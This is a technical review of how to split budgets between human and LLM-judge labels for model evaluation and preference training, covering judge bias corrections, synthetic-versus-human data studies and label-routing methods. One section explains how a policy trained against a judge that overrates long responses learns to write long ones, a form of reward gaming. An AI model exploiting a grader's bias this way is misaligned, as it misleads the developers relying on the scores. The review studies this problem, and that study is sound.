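The last row gives the break-even price of a better judge. A 95%-accurate judge has a correlation of 0.9, so its bracket is (0.497 + 0.9√c_j)², which equals the cheaper judge's 0.782 when c_j is about $0.185. It is worth paying up to 18 times as much per score to go from 85% accuracy to 95%. That would cover a leading model with a lot of reasoning, if the reasoning raises accuracy to 95%.

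Expensive labels raise the break-even price. If a lawyer's comparison costs $150, as in the earlier example, and the cheap judge agrees with lawyers 85% of the time, a judge that agrees 95% of the time would be worth about $15 a score. But almost all the money would still go to the lawyers (over 99% with the cheap judge).

These figures use the best weight for the judge. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best mix of labels and judge scores with the weight fixed at 1. With the same prices and the 85%-accurate judge, its rule gives about 9 scores per label and cuts variance by 31%, so tuning the weight cuts variance by another 9 percentage points at no extra cost. With the weight fixed at 1, a judge that is less than about 75% accurate is not worth using in the balanced case.

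All of these formulas require ρ, which the developer can only estimate from pairs that both the judge and people have labelled. A pilot of 100 labels costs $130, and the labels can count towards the final total. If the pilot overestimates ρ by chance, the developer will buy too few labels and get a less precise result than planned.

### Using the judge to choose the sample

A simpler procedure gets most of the same benefit without any correction. The developer sorts the pairs by the judge's score, divides them into ten groups, and has people label the same fraction of each group. The developer then averages the labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge affects only which pairs people see, so its bias can't affect the result. Sampling from every group also prevents the chance imbalance that step 4 corrected for, where the sample contains too many pairs that the judge scored as losses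 for the new model.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences by hiding the labels and revealing a quarter of them. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large as with them, depending on the dataset and the judge. Correcting with the judge's scores instead of grouping reduced the error by almost the same amount. Once the pairs were in ten groups, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 3.5% of the error. The grouping and the correction evidently use the same information, so a developer can't add the two savings together.

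The savings were larger for checking whether a cited source supported an answer. For 19 question-answering systems, random sampling without groups had 1.5 to 3 times the error. Checking an answer against a source is probably easier than finding the answer, and Dorner and colleagues expected savings of more than half on tasks where checking is easier.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is best to send people the pairs where the judge is least sure, if the judge's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. But when Liu, Zou and colleagues shifted labels this way on the 19 systems, the effect ranged from a 50% reduction in error to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut a group's labels from 25 to 5 because the judge was almost certain that the answers in it had good support, although people found that only 77% of them did.

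Because of confident mistakes like these, equal fractions are the safer default. Scoring each system more precisely also didn't always help pick the best one, since a ranking depends on the differences between systems. A developer who mainly needs a ranking should test the procedure on rankings.

### When the correction fails

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled pairs as on the rest. Drawing the labelled pairs at random ensures this. Reusing last month's labels to correct this month's scores does not, and neither does choosing each comparison based on earlier results, as some leaderboards do. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a separate method for such leaderboards.

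Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulate a judge that approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If a quarter of an older model's responses are good, the judge overrates that model by 20 points. If half of a new model's responses are good, the judge reports 60%, and subtracting the same 20 points gives 40% instead of the true 50%. The correction fails because the judge's average error changes with the share of good responses, even though its approval rates for good and bad responses stay the same.

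Their remedy is to measure the two approval rates separately. If the judge approves a share p of all responses, the true share of good ones is

(p − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3)

which is 50% when p is 60%, whatever the old model was like. The disadvantage is lower precision. With balanced outcomes and symmetric errors, this correction beats using the labels alone only if the judge is more than about 85.4% accurate. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

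That result applies only to their correction, and another method can do better. With an 85%-accurate judge and unlimited scores, 1,000 labels are worth about 960 under their method and 1,960 under prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The gap is exactly the original 1,000 labels, because their method ignores the win rate among the labelled responses. Ignoring it makes sense if the labels come from an old model, but wastes information if they are a random sample from the new one.

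A developer can also reuse old labels to correct a judge's scores, then check that the correction still holds for a new model. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a correction on one model's responses and tested it on four other models, using a small labelled sample from each. It held for three of them. For the fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were off by 0.31. With labels for 5% of the responses, the method ranked pairs of models correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. However, the labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one but doesn't show that either can replace human labellers.

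Some developers try to remove a judge's bias without any human labels, by adding a term for response length to the Bradley-Terry model and subtracting its estimated effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone cannot separate bias from quality. If long responses keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may be biased toward length. The model predicts the same outcomes if its quality estimate for every long response goes up by some amount and its estimate of the judge's length bias goes down by the same amount. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, the data gave no information on how to split the two, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

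The usual correction for length bias in effect assumes that length and quality are unrelated. It helped when that was roughly true and did harm once the correlation between them passed a threshold, which fell between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setup. Xu and colleagues suggest first testing the correction on ten or more trusted labels, or having the judge compare the same content written at two lengths. In their tests with known answers, the correction helped five cheap but competent judges. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, found 82% of the top five responses with the correction, up from 50% without it. Leading models showed no such bias.

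With very few labels, accepting a little bias can make an estimate more accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels to set a plausible range for the judge's error rates and rules out estimates that would need rates outside it. This method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when it also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. The factor-of-two limit applies only to unbiased estimates, so it doesn't cover this method. But a developer who needs to defend a close result may not want an estimate that is biased in an unknown direction.

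Asking people an easier question may also save money. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a person who can either give a response its true score or, for less money, say which of two AI-generated scores is closer to the truth. They prove that some true scores are still needed, because both AI scores may be too high and no number of comparisons between them would reveal it. Comparisons are worth adding only if they give enough information for their price. They tested the method on politeness ratings and derived the comparisons from existing human scores, so the test doesn't show how much cheaper or less accurate real comparisons would be.

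### Why the savings don't carry over to training

An evaluation needs only one number, so errors in a judge's individual verdicts don't matter if the average error is known. They matter a great deal in training, because training rewards individual responses.

Suppose the judge overrates long responses by 15 points and underrates short ones by 5, and the policy writes equal numbers of each. The average error is 5 points, and subtracting it gives the correct win rate. This correction doesn't help when training the policy, because subtracting 5 points from every score leaves the judge's 20-point bias towards long responses unchanged. The policy therefore learns to write long responses. Once all its responses are long, the average error is 15 points, so the evaluation will also be wrong until the developer buys new labels.

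The value of each additional label also falls at a different rate in training than in evaluation. In an evaluation, doubling both the labels and the judge scores always halves the variance. In training, doubling the labels has no such reliable effect, as the reward model experiments showed. Kim similarly distinguishes human ratings that are themselves the quantity of interest from labels used to improve a model's predictions on future cases. The 92% share for people is therefore sensible for measuring a win rate with that judge at those prices, but it is no guide to how much of a training budget should go to people.

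## For the same money, does human or synthetic preference data train the better model?

An early comparison, by Lee and colleagues in 2023, matched the number of human and synthetic labels rather than the money spent on them. They took existing human comparisons for three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and had Google's PaLM 2 L label the same pairs of responses. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's, then used each to train a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 L. People rated the policies' responses.

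On summaries, people preferred the policy trained on the judge's labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which raised their win rates. Correcting for length cut the rates to 59% and 61%, leaving the gap between them unchanged. On helpful dialogue, the win rates were 63% with the judge's labels and 64% with human labels. When people compared the two trained policies directly, neither had a clear lead on either task. On harmless dialogue, the judge's labels did better. Raters found 88% of that policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

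The summarization data held about 92,000 pairs. At the researchers' own prices, human labels for all of them would cost about $62,000 and the judge's labels $5,500, so a developer who wants 92,000 labels is better off buying the judge's. A developer with only $5,500 could buy either the judge's 92,000 labels or about 8,200 human ones. The judge's labels should train a policy at least as good, unless adding human labels beyond the first 8,200 makes a policy worse. Nobody trained a policy on the smaller human set, though, so the advantage could be large or close to nothing. We also can't tell from the experiment what would happen with ten times the money, when more human labels might still help but more synthetic data might not.

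### The same budget for each side

Banerjee and colleagues instead spent the same amount on human and synthetic preference data. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, in this case the preferred response in each pair. The second was direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

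For helpfulness, the human data came from HelpSteer3, Anthropic's comparisons and SHP, a set of Reddit comments ranked by votes. For summarization, it came from the comparisons that OpenAI published in 2020. The synthetic data was the set priced earlier. Each synthetic pair cost a cent or two, compared with $1.30 for a human pair, so the same money buys far more synthetic pairs.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
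|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

The researchers also trained at $200 and $300, and ran every combination twice with different random seeds. They used a win rate as a proxy for alignment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged each policy's response against a reference response on 2,048 test prompts.

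On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Policies trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained baseline up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarization, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first $100. With human data, win rates for Olmo and Llama stayed near zero until the budget reached $13,000, and even then all three models scored below their best results with synthetic data. Llama reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

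This ranking would hold even if human comparisons cost far less than the prices the researchers tested. Synthetic data gets near its peak on helpfulness for $400, and 10,000 human comparisons would have to cost 4 cents each to match that. Realistically, comparisons of HelpSteer3's long examples would cost more than the tested prices, which would widen the gap.

On summarization, synthetic pairs trained the model better than the same number of human pairs, at least as scored by this judge, so price wasn't the main reason for their advantage. The first $100 bought about 5,200 synthetic pairs, which produced most of a gain that 10,000 human pairs never matched.

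### When a little human data does harm

Qwen could already summarize fairly well before any training, with a win rate of 41%. The win rate fell to 33% after training on 76 human comparisons, and to 20% after 230. It then recovered slowly, to 28% with 769 comparisons, 42% with 6,000 and 52% with 10,000. Another 2,000 comparisons cost $2,600 and added one point.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set can damage an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Olmo and Llama had almost none of this ability to begin with, so they had little to lose. On these figures, a developer with a capable model would have done better not to spend $1,000 on human comparisons.

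That conclusion is probably too harsh, because the researchers used nearly the same training recipe at every budget. Two passes over 769 examples, in batches of 16, update the model about 96 times in each stage. The $1,000 synthetic run for helpfulness updates it more than 12,000 times. A team with only 769 comparisons would adjust the number of passes and the learning rate to suit the smaller dataset, which might avoid some of the damage.

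### Human data is not all alike

The three human sources for helpfulness gave very different results. Results with HelpSteer3 kept improving as the budget grew. Results with SHP levelled off or declined, and fell below the untrained baseline for all three models. Anthropic's comparisons came in between, although the test prompts came from Anthropic's data, so training on data from the same source as the test was evidently not enough to ensure good results.

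SHP's preferences come from votes, like the StackExchange data discussed earlier, so they aren't human labels in the strict sense. A joke can outscore a useful answer, and an early or prominent comment collects more votes because more people see it. Banerjee and colleagues limited the set to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a large difference in score, and took one pair per post. None of this closed the gap, and they conclude that the preferences themselves are the problem.

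An older result suggests that the comments themselves are also part of the problem. Lee and colleagues had tried SHP too, and neither the original preferences nor a judge's labels brought a meaningful improvement once they corrected for length. Better labels alone are therefore unlikely to make the data useful. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write like the preferred response, and in SHP even the best response is written in the style of a forum comment.

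### The mixtures that failed

Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Mixed data almost always did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and sometimes worse than both. On summarization, every mixture left Llama between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% from human data alone and 72% from synthetic data alone. Qwen on helpfulness came closest to being an exception. At some splits, one of its two runs slightly beat the best result from human data, but the average did not.

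The researchers suggest that mixing may dilute the better source, but simple dilution doesn't fully explain the result. With 99% of the money going to people, the summarization mixture contained 9,900 human pairs, nearly as many as the pure human run, and about 6,700 synthetic pairs, more than the $100 worth that had produced most of the synthetic gain. The mixture did worse than either source alone, even though it contained enough of each to do well by itself.

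The mixture may have failed because it combined examples with different styles and different ideas of a good summary. A model that learns from both may settle on something that is good by neither standard. The summary lengths are consistent with this, averaging 213 tokens after training on human data, 92 after synthetic data and only 37 after the mixture. If so, we can infer little from the failure about mixtures in which people and a judge label the same kind of responses. Lee and colleagues tried something closer to that, training one reward model on both kinds of labels, and found neither a gain nor a significant loss compared with human labels alone.

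### Who wrote the responses?

The human and synthetic data in the dollar-matched study differ in their text as well as their labels, which is the most serious problem with using the study to compare people with judges. In the synthetic data, a recent assistant model wrote both responses, and supervised fine-tuning trained the policy to imitate the preferred one. The human data for summarization pairs labels with summaries from 2020 or earlier, so a policy trained on it learns to imitate much older models, however good the labels are.

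Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that AI feedback had mostly been making up for fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model. The standard recipe at the time was to fine-tune a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then train it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But models that were only fine-tuned, on answers written by GPT-4, matched or beat the full recipe every time.

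Something similar may explain much of the synthetic advantage on summarization. The generator in the 2026 study is about the same size as the policies and had already been through supervised fine-tuning as an assistant. The first $100 of its data may mostly have taught the policies what the generator had already learned, such as writing a short summary and then stopping. The generator's own win rate would help test this. If it were also near 72%, the preference labels would explain little of the advantage.

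The synthetic helpfulness data also fit the test more closely. Each generation prompt included a sample conversation from Anthropic's dataset, and the researchers filtered the results to match that dataset's lengths. But Anthropic's own human comparisons fit the test at least as well and did worse than HelpSteer3, so fit can't be the whole explanation.

The dollar-matched study did not include a policy trained on new human labels of newly generated pairs, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer. A developer ordering human labels today doesn't have to use summaries from 2020, and could generate 10,000 new pairs for a couple of dollars and pay people $13,000 to label them. The study's results are therefore a good guide to whether to train on old public datasets, but a weaker guide to whether to hire annotators.

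### Changing only the labeller

Studies that keep the responses fixed find a much smaller difference. In one such study, a 2023 experiment at Google, human and AI labels performed equally well on two tasks, and AI labels did better on the third.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested a labeller at the other extreme of price. They trained OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on part of Anthropic's human-labelled data and had it label the rest. Policies of up to 13 billion parameters did as well with its labels as with the human ones, or better, by gold reward. GPT-4 also rated the two kinds of policy about equal when it compared their responses to 100 prompts. Using a labeller with 1.3 billion or 8 billion parameters instead made little difference. GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the human labels, sometimes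 did worse as a labeller than OPT-125M.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, repeated this test and added their own method. They trained the small labeller as an ordinary reward model and weighted each pair from 0 to 1 by the labeller's confidence. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above that of the same policy before preference training. The averages here, calculated from their published scores, cover policies of 13 and 14 billion parameters and three training methods.

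| Task | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | Confidence-weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat comparisons | 69.1% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 57.5% | 61.9% |

Another figure in the same paper makes these strong results for cheap labels hard to trust. On the chat data, the small models trained by Tao and Li's method agreed with the human labels on only 52% to 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, yet the policies trained on those labels scored as well as the ones trained on human labels. Either the human labels were very poor or the score hardly depends on the labels, and in both cases a tie with human labels is not much of an achievement.

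The human labels may have been part of the problem. Tao and Li found that when their small model disagreed with the human annotator, the model's choice was the better response nearly half the time. The confidence-weighted labellers agreed with people on about 64% of pairs, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers. A model trained on tens of thousands of labels can also average out some of their random error, so its label for a new pair may be less noisy than one from another person.

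The comparison isn't quite even, though. Afzali and colleagues weighted the model's labels but not the human labels, so some of the advantage may come from giving doubtful pairs less weight, which a developer could also do with human data. Each policy also seems to have been compared against its own starting point, which itself depended on the labels. The researchers ran each experiment once.

The small labeller learned from 30% of the human labels, or about 51,000 of the chat comparisons, which would cost roughly $66,000 at $1.30 each. The experiment therefore supports using synthetic labels only for the later part of a large order, after people have labelled the first part.

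*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) includes human raters and a comparison with random labels, which these studies lack. Its labeller was a probe, like the cheap rubric judge described earlier. With direct preference optimization, the policy trained on the probe's labels clearly beat one trained on random labels but lost to one trained on 50,000 original human labels. With IPO, a related method, the policy trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on human labels in 76% of comparisons. Each result rests on only about 42 comparisons, so neither is precise. But if the training method can change which policy wins, the difference between the labellers is probably not large.

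These experiments suggest that, for ordinary chat and summaries, a model's labels are about as useful for training as a crowdworker's labels on the same responses. Since they also cost a hundredth as much, they are the better first purchase. None of these studies used careful or expert human labels, so they don't show that a model's labels can replace those.

### How far to trust the win rates

A judge model picked the winners in the dollar-matched study, and it could favour data labelled by another judge model. Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models for labelling and evaluation, but the two judges' instructions overlapped a good deal. Both summarization prompts list coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria, in similar words, and both include an instruction to give less weight to polished prose. The policy trained on synthetic data was therefore learning criteria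 close to those used to test it.

The evaluation prompt also instructs the judge to prefer a short, tidy summary to one that is longer than the post or contains repeated or unrelated text, even if the latter covers more. The untrained models' outputs averaged 469 tokens, and the policies trained on human data wrote more than twice as much as those trained on synthetic data. Much of the early gap may therefore come from failing to stop rather than from summarizing badly. The helpfulness evaluation had no such rule, and the policies trained on synthetic data won with shorter answers. That makes the helpfulness result more convincing, since judges usually favour long answers.

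The researchers compared their judge with two people on 50 responses per task:

- **Helpfulness:** the judge agreed with the two people 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time.
- **Summarization:** the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

Both people were among the paper's authors, and with 50 comparisons each figure could easily be off by 6 or 7 points. The judge seems to be about as good as another person. But if two careful readers agree on only 60% of summaries, where guessing would give about 50%, it isn't clear that a win rate of 72% instead of 59% reflects a difference most people would notice. A second, larger judge, tested on far more comparisons, agreed with the first on 66% of summaries and 84% of helpfulness responses, which is reassuring about helpfulness but much less so about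 summaries.

Other work suggests that judges at least pick the better model when the difference is big. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small test in which four judges and a group of non-expert people compared the same policy before and after training. The judges' majority vote favored the trained version 63% of the time and the original 13%. People preferred the trained version 51% of the time and the original 9%, with far more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained version scores 75% with the judges and 71% with the people.

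Two seeds are enough to establish the large gaps, because both runs gave curves of the same shape. They are weak evidence for small differences, such as whether $13,000 of human data beat synthetic data on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen. That comparison also slightly disadvantages human data, which was tried once at the large budget, while the synthetic figure is the best of five budgets.

Even when people judge the comparisons, a policy can have a good win rate while the quality of its answers falls. Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on GPT-3.5's labels and had about 20 people evaluate it on 240 prompts. The evaluators preferred the trained policy 58% of the time. But when they marked each response as satisfactory or not, requiring it to be honest, harmless and useful, the share that passed fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, or 11 fewer good answers. The policy had learned to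 give more detail and a better layout, but it also made more mistakes. The study didn't include a policy trained on human labels, and such a policy might have done the same, since crowdworkers also like detail.

### What would raise the ceiling?

Adding synthetic preference data stops improving the model after a few hundred dollars, so a developer with $13,000 still has most of the budget left. Spending the rest on more pairs from the same source is a poor use of the money, but the best performance synthetic data can produce isn't fixed.

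Faulty data may explain some of the decline. As Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell by 8 points at $1,000, the share of its responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, which is more than enough to account for the drop. Banerjee and colleagues recommend tracking this share during training because it costs almost nothing to measure, though a steady share doesn't prove that further training is safe. If the policy learned to stop mid-sentence from unfinished examples, removing them would cost even less.

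A lack of variety is harder to fix. The generator tended to fall back on a few templates whatever character the researchers asked it to play, and cleaning removed roughly half of what it wrote. The hundred-thousandth conversation from one model adds little to the first ten thousand. Using several generators, or prompts from real users, would probably help more than generating more conversations with the same model.

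A stronger generator is the most promising purchase, given what Sharma and colleagues found about GPT-4's answers. It is also cheap, because writing the responses was such a small part of the bill. But the same researchers warn that once a policy has learned from a strong model's answers, feedback from a model of similar strength adds little. A stronger generator raises the quality the policy can reach, but it may also leave less for the judge's feedback to improve.

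It is unclear how much a better judge improves the trained policy. When Lee and colleagues improved the judge's instructions, its agreement with people rose by only 2 points, yet people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time. Replacing the judge with one as small as the policy cut agreement from 78% to 63%, but the trained policy's win rate over the starting model fell only from 71% to 68%. These results are hard to reconcile, and each rests on a single pair of policies.

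How the judge was used mattered at least as much. When the same small judge scored responses during training, the trained model's win rate over the starting model was 74%, compared with 68% when the judge labelled a fixed set of pairs for a reward model. However, the developer pays for scoring during training on every run.

For questions with a known answer, the surest way to improve a judge's labels is to check the answer first. When Li and colleagues had Tencent's judge do this, the accuracy of its labels rose from 56% to 80% on maths and from 48% to 82% on multiple-choice questions. The share of satisfactory responses then rose over training to 65%, and people still preferred the trained policy 57% of the time. Satisfaction with the maths answers didn't change, so the main benefit was to stop the policy from getting worse in other areas.

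Where no such check exists, the judge's confidence can partly substitute for it. Afzali and colleagues found that training on only the most confident 30% of a small model's labels worked better than training on all of them. When a judge votes 32 times on each pair, the agreement among its votes already measures its confidence, and a developer could give less weight to pairs with split votes.

None of these steps corrects a judge that is confidently wrong about what people want. Correcting it takes human labels, though perhaps not many. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a model label every pair, then used human labels to correct the ones it had most likely got wrong. They report matching the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

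## How should a budget be divided between people and models?

When a developer can buy both accurate labels and cheap ones, the best way to divide the budget depends on its size. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measured this on yes-or-no questions with known answers, taken from tests of science, reading and everyday reasoning. A correct label, which stood in for an expert's, cost a notional $1. A weak label cost $0.10 and came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model with some training on the task. The model trained on the labels was Llama-3 8B. Both models came out in early 2024 and are far behind current ones.

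### Weak labels first, then correct ones

Llama was trained first on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. With $64 or less, spending everything on weak labels worked best, because 64 correct labels are too few to teach the task. With $256 to $512, a mix of many weak labels and some correct ones worked best. From about $1,024, correct labels alone worked best.

The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published share of labels, which is rounded.

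| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

A $257 budget should go to roughly 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones. Nine in ten labels are then weak, but they are so cheap that they take only about half the money. Putting two example questions in the prompt costs almost nothing and added 5 points at a budget of $65, as much as raising spending on labels from $1,025 to $4,097.

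Llama learns from weak labels what the task is, but after a while more of them add little. When Mallen and Belrose cut the price of a weak label to a cent, $65 could buy 6,500 of them, and accuracy reached 74%. At budgets of $257 or more, the lower price made no difference to accuracy. The gap between a cent and a dollar is close to the current price gap between a judge's label and a crowdworker's. If the pattern carries over to preference labels, a developer who can already afford a few hundred human labels would gain little from an even cheaper judge.

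The dollars are notional, so it is safer to read the thresholds as numbers of correct labels. If a lawyer's comparison costs $150, the $256 budget corresponds to about $38,000 and the $1,024 budget to about $154,000. Many projects that need experts would fall in that range, where a mixture may be best.

The experiment's budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels that the weak model first trained on. At $1 each, those labels would cost about as much as the largest budget. A developer can avoid this cost by prompting a capable judge instead of training one.

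### What changes with better models

Larger models need fewer correct labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. Training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but it brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, reached 92% with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels were not worth buying for it at any budget they could test. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's own post-training may have made this exam especially easy for the model.

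Adding correct labels helps less when the weak labels already do better on their own, as they did when a 4-billion-parameter model supplied them. Judges and trained models have both improved a great deal since 2024, so the thresholds for current models could be higher or lower.

The experiment also measures accuracy on questions whose answers the models had probably partly learned in pretraining. A few dozen labels can be enough to show such a model what the task is, but they are less likely to teach it how a company's customers like their complaints answered, which it couldn't have learned in pretraining.

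### Predicting which comparisons need a person

Mallen and Belrose's main method doesn't consider which questions get the correct labels. HyPER (hybrid preference routing) is based on the idea that people and judge models are good at different comparisons. Miranda (2024) describes how it works in *Hybrid preferences*, a post from the research institute Ai2.

The researchers built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons with labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They then made many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on some comparisons and GPT-4's on the rest, trained a reward model on each version and scored each model on RewardBench. They fitted a quadratic regression to predict that score from counts of the kinds of comparison people had labelled, such as those with long prompts or two very similar responses.

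Once the regression is fitted, predicting the score of a new mixture takes almost no compute. The program compares many mixtures and picks the one with the highest predicted score, without training a reward model on each.

On MultiPref, a mixture of about 37% human labels and 63% model labels beat human labels alone. For 10,000 comparisons at $1.30 each, that mixture would reduce the cost of human labels from $13,000 to about $4,800, and labeling the rest with a judge model at one cent each would add about $63. Mixtures also beat all-human labels on other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm.

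Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that a judge can handle the simple prompts, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a judge. A developer can use this pattern as a rough guide without building the predictor. It also implies that sending the hardest prompts to crowdworkers can waste money, although experts might do better on them.

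The people who built MultiPref did not save money themselves, because they needed human labels on every comparison to fit the regression. A developer saves money only if the predictor also works on new data. Relying on RewardBench scores is another weakness. Skywork-Reward-V2 compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on seven other measures. A mixture that does well on RewardBench may therefore not be the best for training a policy.

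*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that the HyPER experiments covered reward models and best-of-n sampling but not policy training. Its method divides labeling between people and a model for direct preference optimization. It also examines how well the resulting labels represent different groups of users, which an average score can hide. If the judge predicts one group's choices well and another's badly, the human labels should go mainly to the second group.

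### Sending people the judge's likely mistakes

RLTHF looks for errors after the judge has labelled everything. Xu and colleagues use a reward model to find them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. If it scores GPT-4o's choice much higher than the other response, the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data and is probably right. If it scores the choice about the same or lower, the label is suspect.
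3. The program reverses the labels that conflict most with the reward model's scores, and people label the next most suspicious pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, together with GPT-4o's most reliable labels. The search for errors then starts again.

To save on labels, the researchers ran this cycle on a random quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's chat comparisons, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

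They also trained policies on the finished labels. The table shows each policy's win rate against the same model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF slightly beat full human labelling, probably because the reward model averaged out some of the annotators' random errors. At $1.30 per pair, labelling 6% of 100,000 pairs would cost $7,800, compared with $130,000 for all of them. RLTHF also made up for a weaker judge. On summaries, GPT-4o mini's labels alone gave a win rate of 56.4%, and correction raised it to 62.4%, about the same as with GPT-4o.

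The accuracy figures in the RLTHF test are surprisingly high, because Bai and colleagues' formula predicts only about 72% for a 100-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 of Anthropic's human labels. The human labels in that test were probably more consistent than the originals, so a developer who hires ordinary crowdworkers should expect a smaller gain. The experiment also used existing human labels instead of collecting new ones.

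RLTHF has a more serious weakness with systematic errors. Its reward model can help detect a wrong label only if that label conflicts with most of the others. If GPT-4o nearly always picks the longer response, the reward model will learn to score longer responses higher, and those labels will look reliable. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, amounting to under 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 labels. This check would catch a judge that gets the task badly wrong but could easily miss a modest bias. It would be sensible to add a larger random sample, and 500 labels would cost only $650.

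A developer can also start from an acceptable amount of error instead of a budget. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that sends experts the cases where a model is least certain, and keeps the total labelling error below a chosen limit with high probability. It treats the experts' labels as correct, so the limit doesn't cover the experts' mistakes.

### Using human labels to filter millions of pairs

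Liu and colleagues used human labels on a much larger scale for Skywork-Reward-V2. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all containing text written by language models, and tried to keep only those with trustworthy labels.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from a group of judges and tested it on human-checked pairs. They then searched the public data for similar pairs, adding up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. The judges labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in their instructions.

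In the second stage, the researchers replaced people with another reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs. A pair could stay if its original label matched this model's output and that of the judges or the best reward model from the first stage. About 26 million pairs remained at the end.

In a test on an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model trained on the small starting set. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

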